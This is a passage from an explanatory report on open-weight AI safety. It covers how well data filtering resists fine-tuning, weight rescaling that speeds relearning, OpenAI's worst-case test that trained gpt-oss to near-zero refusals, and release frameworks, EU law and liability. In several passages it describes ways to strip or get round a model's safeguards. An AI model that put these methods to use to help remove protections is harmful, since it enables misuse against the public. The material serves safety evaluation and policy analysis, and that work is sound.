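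| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression made the attacker's work about 20 times greater. It barely affected the model's predictions of general text, but it did some damage in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

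The column for filtering alone shows how little text was needed to undo the filter by this measure. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of one book, and even 2.09 million is only about 0.01% of what the largest model was pretrained on. These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* used questions about specific facts. The models also differ greatly in size. Until someone applies both measures to the same large models, the amount of retraining that filtering can withstand will remain very uncertain.

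It is also unclear how far these results extend to models that work on biological sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that data filtering has been the preferred safeguard for these models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, but other researchers improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

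### Does a filtered model resist because it lacks knowledge?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenge the natural explanation for the *Deep Ignorance* result, which is that the filtered model relearns slowly because the information is missing. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), they argue that how fast a model relearns depends on its *parameterisation*, meaning its particular weights, and that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour.

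If a model has two weights, a and b, and its answers depend only on their product, it answers every question the same way with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 4 and b = ¼. The two versions also contain the same information about any subject.

They learn at different speeds, however. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other, so for a small step

change in ab ∝ a² + b²

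This sum is 2 for the first version and about 16 for the second, so the second starts out learning about eight times as fast. Large language models also contain sets of weights where one can scale some up and others down to compensate, without changing any answer.

Therefore, no measure of a model's information can by itself guarantee slow relearning. The guarantee would have to hold for every version of the model with the same information, including the one that relearns fastest, and an attacker may be able to convert one version into another with little effort.

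The guarantee might still be useful if even the fastest version were slow, but Rosati and colleagues built an example in which it is fast. The input X is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is X, and the model outputs aX. With a = 0, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The average error is ½(a − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, after which the model is always right. Before that step, the model had no information about the task but lacked only one connection. A filtered language model could be in a similar position if ordinary biology texts had taught it nearly everything it needs.

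The team then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. It rescaled the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly, without changing either model's answers. It then fine-tuned the two originals and the two rescaled versions on WMDP biology questions. The table shows how all four scored on 100 other questions after fine-tuning.

| Model | As published | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
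| Unfiltered | 60.0% | 42.7% (to learn slower) |
| Filtered | 45.3% | 54.0% (to learn faster) |

Rescaling closed more than half of the gap between the published models. It also made the unfiltered model, which was trained on all the biothreat documents, look about as resistant to relearning as the filtered one. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues' experiment is too limited to support the claim in their introduction that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was "simply artifacts of the parameterization". It ran for 293 updates and used multiple-choice questions, while the original experiment by O'Brien and colleagues ran for 10,000 steps and used scientific text. The rescaled filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one, and with 100 questions a score can easily be off by five points. The argument about learning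 speed also assumes the simplest training algorithm, and others may respond differently to rescaling.

More importantly, rescaling may help an attacker teach a filtered model faster, but it cannot supply the facts to teach. The attacker still has to collect dangerous text, and O'Brien and colleagues rest most of their hope on the difficulty of doing so. The rescaling paper's discussion section is more modest than its introduction and says that the result limits what developers can certify, not whether filtering is useful. The paper does refute the assumption that recovery will be slow because the information is gone. A developer that wants to claim recovery will be slow has to test this directly, against attackers who are free to rescale the model first.

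### Looking it up

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on paper abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences they tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

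This matters more as people connect models to search engines and give them long tasks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the material, a person could use it without the model, so the model adds little. That argument is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a project that requires finding, comparing and applying hundreds of papers, which is where a novice most needs help. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also search it badly, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

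A company that hosts its model could use the same weakness to its advantage by training the model without the dangerous knowledge, keeping that knowledge in a separate database, and connecting the two only for users it has vetted.

### Testing the worst case before release

No safeguard in the weights is reliable, so a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. In *worst-case testing*, the developer trains a private copy of the model towards misuse and measures what it can do. Testing only the published version can understate the danger, because a model can score zero on a dangerous task by refusing it.

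Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance to bring the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, close to zero refusals of unsafe requests without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

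The team compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

In biology, the additional training improved the model's performance a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The model never beat o3, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early, and practice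 at hacking did not fix them.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High capability in either subject. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The study also provides indirect evidence on light filtering of training data. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both models, they did about equally well in biology. Halving the data is evidently not enough, which fits the view that filtering has to be thorough to work.

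Tests like these can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a better attacker might get more out of it. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their attack may have been weaker than it could have been, including small training sets, simple tools and no attempt to add back the filtered documents. But they did not give the rival open models the same training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They also warn that if each release is judged only against the last, a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

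The reassuring result in cybersecurity applied to one model at one time. About a year later, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it towards misuse before release. Their survey draws heavily on models from 2025, so it may have missed a more recent case. Anthropic, a competitor, published a comparable test of GLM-5.3 about a month after its weights were released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends that developers treat worst-case tests as a necessary step before releasing weights, and that the tests cover the whole range of changes someone might make, including fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another.

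### What researchers still have to work out

Researchers have not agreed on how to test these safeguards. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which concern measurement. Researchers measure an attacker's effort variously in steps, tokens, computing power or working time, which makes their results hard to compare. Results also depend heavily on the attacker's data and settings, and trying every combination is impractical.

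Filtering has other problems at full scale. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might learn things from a few missed documents that a small model would not. A model might also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. In cybersecurity, a filter that removed the information attackers need would also remove much of what defenders need.

The survey also considers release options between fully closed and fully open. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the full model without its cooperation. But attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and researchers do not know how the difficulty grows with size. Sending data back and forth for every token would also slow the model down. Developers could in principle encrypt the published weights so that they work only with the developer's help,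 but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, which are far smaller than leading models.

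## Who decides on release and who answers for misuse

When someone uses a hosted model to commit a crime, the company that trained it often also ran the filters and kept the logs. Publishing the weights splits these roles among different parties. The developer's main chance to prevent misuse comes before release. Afterwards, a host can ban some users, someone else can remove the safeguards, and the person who does the harm may be anonymous and running a private copy. A law can place duties on any of them, but it prevents little unless they can carry out those duties and the authorities can find them if they don't.

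In 2026 Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for developers deciding whether to release a model. It applies only to open-weight models that approach or match the best available models in dangerous subjects. Z.ai makes such release decisions itself, and the framework it helped write presents the company's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access.

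### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework judges a release on four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment:* where the model runs, and what oversight exists there.
- *Threat source:* who or what could cause harm. The possible attackers range from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to organisations with resources like the developer's own.
- *Enabling capability:* what the model makes possible. For open weights, this means what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, rather than how it behaves as released.
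- *Societal resilience:* how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. The framework has no formula for this and relies on an overall judgement.

The framework recommends a lower capability threshold for counting a model as dangerous when its weights are open, but it doesn't give a figure for how much lower. A hosted service can offer a more capable model because its filters and bans reduce some of the risk. Downloaded models lack these protections and are available to every kind of attacker at once, including novices who can use versions whose safeguards experts have removed.

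The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the *green* zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions modified for misuse, and the developer can publish the weights. In the *yellow* zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer can offer the model as a hosted service, give access to vetted researchers, or release it in stages. In the *red* zone, the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model.

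Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A developer can manage the risk of a closed model by checking customers' identities and filtering their requests, but it loses these controls when it publishes the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the rest of society has to deal with the consequences.

### One model, two decisions

Suppose a company has a model that is good at attacking hospital software. The figures below are invented, and multiplying them simplifies the framework's overall judgement.

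| | Hosted service | Public download |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to use it for an attack in a year (threat source) | 200 | 400 |
| Share of them whom nobody stops (deployment environment) | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that each of these succeeds (enabling capability) | 20% | 30% |
| Successful attacks | 4 | 120 |
| Attacks that hospitals can contain (societal resilience) | 30 | 30 |

Hospitals can easily handle the harm expected from misuse of the hosted service, but the harm from a downloadable version would be four times what they can handle. The company can therefore sell access to the model but should not yet publish it.

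Now suppose the company first gives the makers of hospital software six months of access to the model, and their repairs cut an attacker's chance of success from 30% to 5%. A public download would then lead to 20 successful attacks, which hospitals could contain. The delay helps only if the software makers find the flaws and the hospitals install the repairs.

The company could also be wrong about any of these numbers. If 700 people tried instead of 400, there would be 35 successful attacks even after the repairs. A company that underestimates attacks on its hosted service can tighten the filters the next day, but it can't do this for copies people have already downloaded. It therefore needs a larger margin of safety before it releases a model for download.

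### Compared with what?

*Marginal risk* is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do without it. The framework credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. An open model that can do only what cheap, accessible tools already do adds very little risk.

In the hospital example, suppose a rival has already published a similar model, which would lead to 110 attacks a year. If a second model raised the total to 120, its marginal risk would be ten attacks. Holding back the second model would prevent only those ten, and hospitals would still face far more attacks than they could contain. A low marginal risk suggests that one company's restraint would achieve little, but the total risk can still be high.

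Under the framework, how much checking a release needs depends on its marginal risk. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only light measures.

Closed models are a poor baseline for judging how much an open model adds to the risk of misuse, because an attacker may be unable to use them for an attack. If the best closed model could write an attack but its safeguards prevent this, a weaker open model without working safeguards still adds to the danger. A better baseline is the most useful help the attacker can already get, such as an older open-weight model with its refusals removed.

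Each release also changes the baseline for judging the next one. If ten companies release models in turn and each adds ten attacks a year, the yearly total rises by 100, although no single release looks important. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend reviewing the threshold periodically for this reason. Developers could also compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available two years earlier.

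### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties concerning a model on its *provider*, the organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model for download or as a hosted service counts as placing it on the market. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models *with systemic risk*, roughly those that match the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies.

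| Party | Main duties in the EU |
|---|---|
| Developer of an open-source model without systemic risk | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | As above, and also document the model, test it against attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| Someone who modifies a model | None as a provider, unless the change is significant |
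| Company that builds a model into a product | Follow transparency rules for some systems, and sometimes take on the provider's duties |

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption is limited. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, it frees a provider from documenting the model for authorities and for companies that build on it. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. A developer can still qualify if it checks users' identities before they download the model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly.

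The exemption mostly removes paperwork, so it matters much less for misuse than the systemic-risk category does. The duties to test a model against attack and reduce its risks apply only to models with systemic risk. Some dangerous models may fall outside that category. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. A model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time, as GLM-5.3 does, would pass the 10²⁵-operation line only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. If a capable model stayed below that line, the Commission would have to notice it and designate it as having systemic risk.

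These duties began on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can obtain access to a model for testing, order measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, delayed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems but, the National Law Review reports, not those for general-purpose models. The AI Office can therefore put pressure on a developer before release. After release, it might get the developer to stop offering the model, but people who already had copies would still have them.

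From 2 December 2026, the amendments also prohibit certain practices involving AI-generated sexual images. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the amendments' explanatory text lists filtered training data, refusal training, and input and output classifiers among the possible safeguards. When people download a model, only the effects of data filtering and refusal training come with the weights.

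### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the main test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission checks whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

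Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than this threshold. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours to alter GLM-5.3. Even if each chip performed a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second, the total would be about 8 × 10²¹, roughly 1/400 of the threshold. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous changes are too small to trigger the rule.

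A regulator could still argue that removing the refusals significantly changes the systemic risk, however little computing power it takes. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means. But even if the regulator won, it could act only against a modifier it could identify.

A company that builds someone else's model into a product also becomes the model's provider if the original developer explicitly excluded use in the EU and the company sells the product there anyway. The rule prevents products from being sold in the EU with nobody responsible for the model, but it does not cover private copies.

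### Voluntary rules in the United States and China

The US government has relied largely on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

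Mascellino mentions no separate terms for open-weight models. The commitments cover companies that train and deploy frontier models, so a signatory would presumably have to check an open-weight frontier model before publishing it. Deployment controls are much less effective once strangers are running the model. Z.ai, whose release caused the most concern this year, is not a signatory.

An earlier White House plan for vetting advanced models would have exempted open weights, according to three unnamed people familiar with the policy who were cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The plan concerned voluntary reviews of cybersecurity risk and would have focused on the best American models. Open models were less capable, which is a kind of marginal-risk argument for exempting them, but it compares them with closed models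 that have working safeguards. Concordia AI and Z.ai instead recommend a lower threshold for open weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 nine days after the report.

It is unclear whether the exemption survived, but the subject is still under discussion. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, included open-weight security among the priorities for the administration's new task force.

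China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued an AI safety governance framework that addresses open models. According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell people who download a model about its risks and their own responsibilities. This information would help an honest company use a model safely, but it would not stop someone who means to misuse it.

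### Restrict, publish or prepare

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue for restricting the most capable models. They want developers to open a model only when credible evidence shows that the developers can limit its risks, with intermediate levels of access for models that fall short. They also warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. This is fair for new models, since a good record with weaker models is weak evidence that a stronger one is safe.

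Their plan depends on developers acting together. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after very little testing. The first company's caution then hardly reduces the harm. Open-weight models are also only months behind the best closed ones, so holding back a leading model gains limited time. In the hospital example, six months were enough to prevent 100 attacks a year, but only because people used the time for repairs.

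Staged release can also fail early if vetted partners receive the model's weights, because a single leak makes the weights public. If partners instead use the model on the developer's machines, the developer can end their access.

Gomes argues for keeping weights open. He says that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards unsupervised ones, and that authorities then see less of what happens. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted AI chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees at their organisations were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that people evade restrictions, but weaker evidence that restrictions don't reduce serious misuse, because an employee who breaks company policy to save time is very different from someone planning an attack.

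Gomes also points out that closed models have the same weakness wherever customers can fine-tune them. But a company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data or close the service, which a developer can't do once other people have the weights. The failures of closed models reduce the marginal risk of an open one, because attackers have another source of help, but only while those failures last.

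Gomes's argument about power is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of those countries have regions with the chips that AI needs, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power. Most countries can't train an advanced model, so without open weights they depend on a few foreign companies for access to one. Those companies, or their governments, can withdraw that access, as the order against Fable 5 showed. Concordia AI and Z.ai add that open weights let defenders run a model on their own machines, keep sensitive data in-house and adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. Marginal risk is a measure of harm only, so a developer has to weigh it against these benefits.

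However, much of this benefit does not require publishing the most dangerous models. Gomes notes that countries without AI chips download smaller models that run on ordinary servers. Restricting only the few most capable models would leave these smaller ones available, but it would hurt organisations that need the best models and cannot get vetted access, including some defenders.

One proposal would move control from the model weights to the hardware. Chips could report what they are running, and operators could limit unverified work. This might let people share models widely while someone still supervises large-scale use. But existing chips lack these features, the reporting threatens privacy, and small models need so little hardware that it would be hard to cover them all.

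Others would accept that models will spread, and would prepare for attacks. Preparation can include patching software faster, using AI to detect intrusions, and having companies that make DNA to order screen their orders. Unlike withholding one model, these measures also help against models that are already public, and they work even if the attacker is unknown. Their main limitation is speed. A hospital may use the same equipment for ten years, and new vaccines take much longer to produce and distribute than software patches.

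Preparing for misuse doesn't rule out delaying a release. Delay is most justified when the model would give attackers something they can't get elsewhere and defenders can use the extra time. When a similar model is already public, effort does more good going into repairs than into delay.

### What reaches an anonymous user

A licence can forbid crime, weapons work or military use, but somebody has to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly banned military use. Use restrictions also tend to get lost when people modify a model and upload it again, according to Concordia AI and Z.ai. A licence mainly restrains organisations that would lose something by breaching it, such as a company whose customers or investors check that it has the right to use its software. It will not deter someone who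 is already prepared to commit a serious crime, such as breaking into a hospital.

Concordia AI and Z.ai say that after a model's weights are released, the main remaining means of control are the sites that distribute the weights and the companies that deploy the model, because they can still check and monitor users. Requiring these hosts to check their users would affect people who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves. Attackers could still evade these checks by using a false identity, a host in another country, or a copy from a file-sharing network.

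Liability works best against businesses. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, under which a company that deploys a modified model could have to pay for damage the model causes. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it doesn't cover many of the hobbyists who modify models and post them for free.

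A government could instead hold the original developer liable for whatever people do with its weights. The developer would have a strong reason to test a model thoroughly and hold back a dangerous one. But it could do little to reduce its liability after release, so it might stop publishing useful models as well. Concordia AI and Z.ai treat responsibility for a modified model as unsettled.

Criminal law applies to attackers whatever model they use, but courts can punish only those whom investigators find. If investigators catch one attacker in 100, a fine of ten times the proceeds costs the average attacker a tenth of what the crime brings in.
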